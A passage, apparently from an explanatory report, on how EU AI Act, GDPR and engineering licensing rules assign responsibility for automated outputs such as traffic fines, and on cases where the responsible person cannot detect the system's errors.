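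Article 14 of the Act requires that the design of a high-risk system let the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

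Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an authority could train its reviewers and give them a stop button without knowing whether they catch at least half of the errors.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI embedded in regulated products.

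Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may also restrict automated fines. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A related directive has similar rules for criminal law enforcement, so the applicable law can depend on how a country classifies the traffic offence.

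A fine can still fall under Article 22 even if an official clicked to approve it. Green quotes guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that a decision isn't exempt just because a person has "rubberstamped" it. If a reviewer approves a parking fine in three seconds and has no power to investigate, that might count as rubberstamping, though a court would have to look at the whole process. Green also criticises the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, because it leaves the person harmed by an error to find it.

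Engineers are also professionally responsible for the work they sign. In the United States, state licensing rules generally allow an engineer to seal only work done by her or under her direct control and personal supervision, which the profession calls responsible charge. The rules vary by state and country. Using a chatbot or crash model doesn't transfer that responsibility to its supplier. If an engineer signs a crossing design in which a chatbot got the stopping distance wrong, she is as responsible as she would be if a junior colleague had made the error.

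### When the responsible person can't find the error

The law can make someone responsible for an output without giving her any way to check it. These examples show how far apart the two can be:

| Output | Who formally decides | Error that person may be unable to see | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding ticket | Image reviewer | The camera used an old limit | Whoever holds the sign log |
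| Closed warning for a stopped car | Control-room operator | The camera showed the wrong carriageway | A patrol, or an operator with a second camera |
| List of dangerous junctions | Safety engineer | Police records omit most cyclist injuries | An analyst with hospital data |
| Design report drafted by a chatbot | Engineer who signs it | None, if the error is an invented clause | The engineer herself, with the manual |

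In the last case, the engineer can check the manual, so signing without opening it is over-reliance. In the first case, blaming the reviewer would not prevent the next wrong ticket, so the authority should name in writing who checks the sign log.

Tan makes the related point that a recorded human acceptance gives an output authority but doesn't make it correct. An engineer who accepts a junction ranking could therefore record what she checked, such as the traffic counts and the local test results, and state that nobody can confirm an individual forecast. This record doesn't remove her legal responsibility, but it lets the person who sets the budget see how much evidence her signature provides.
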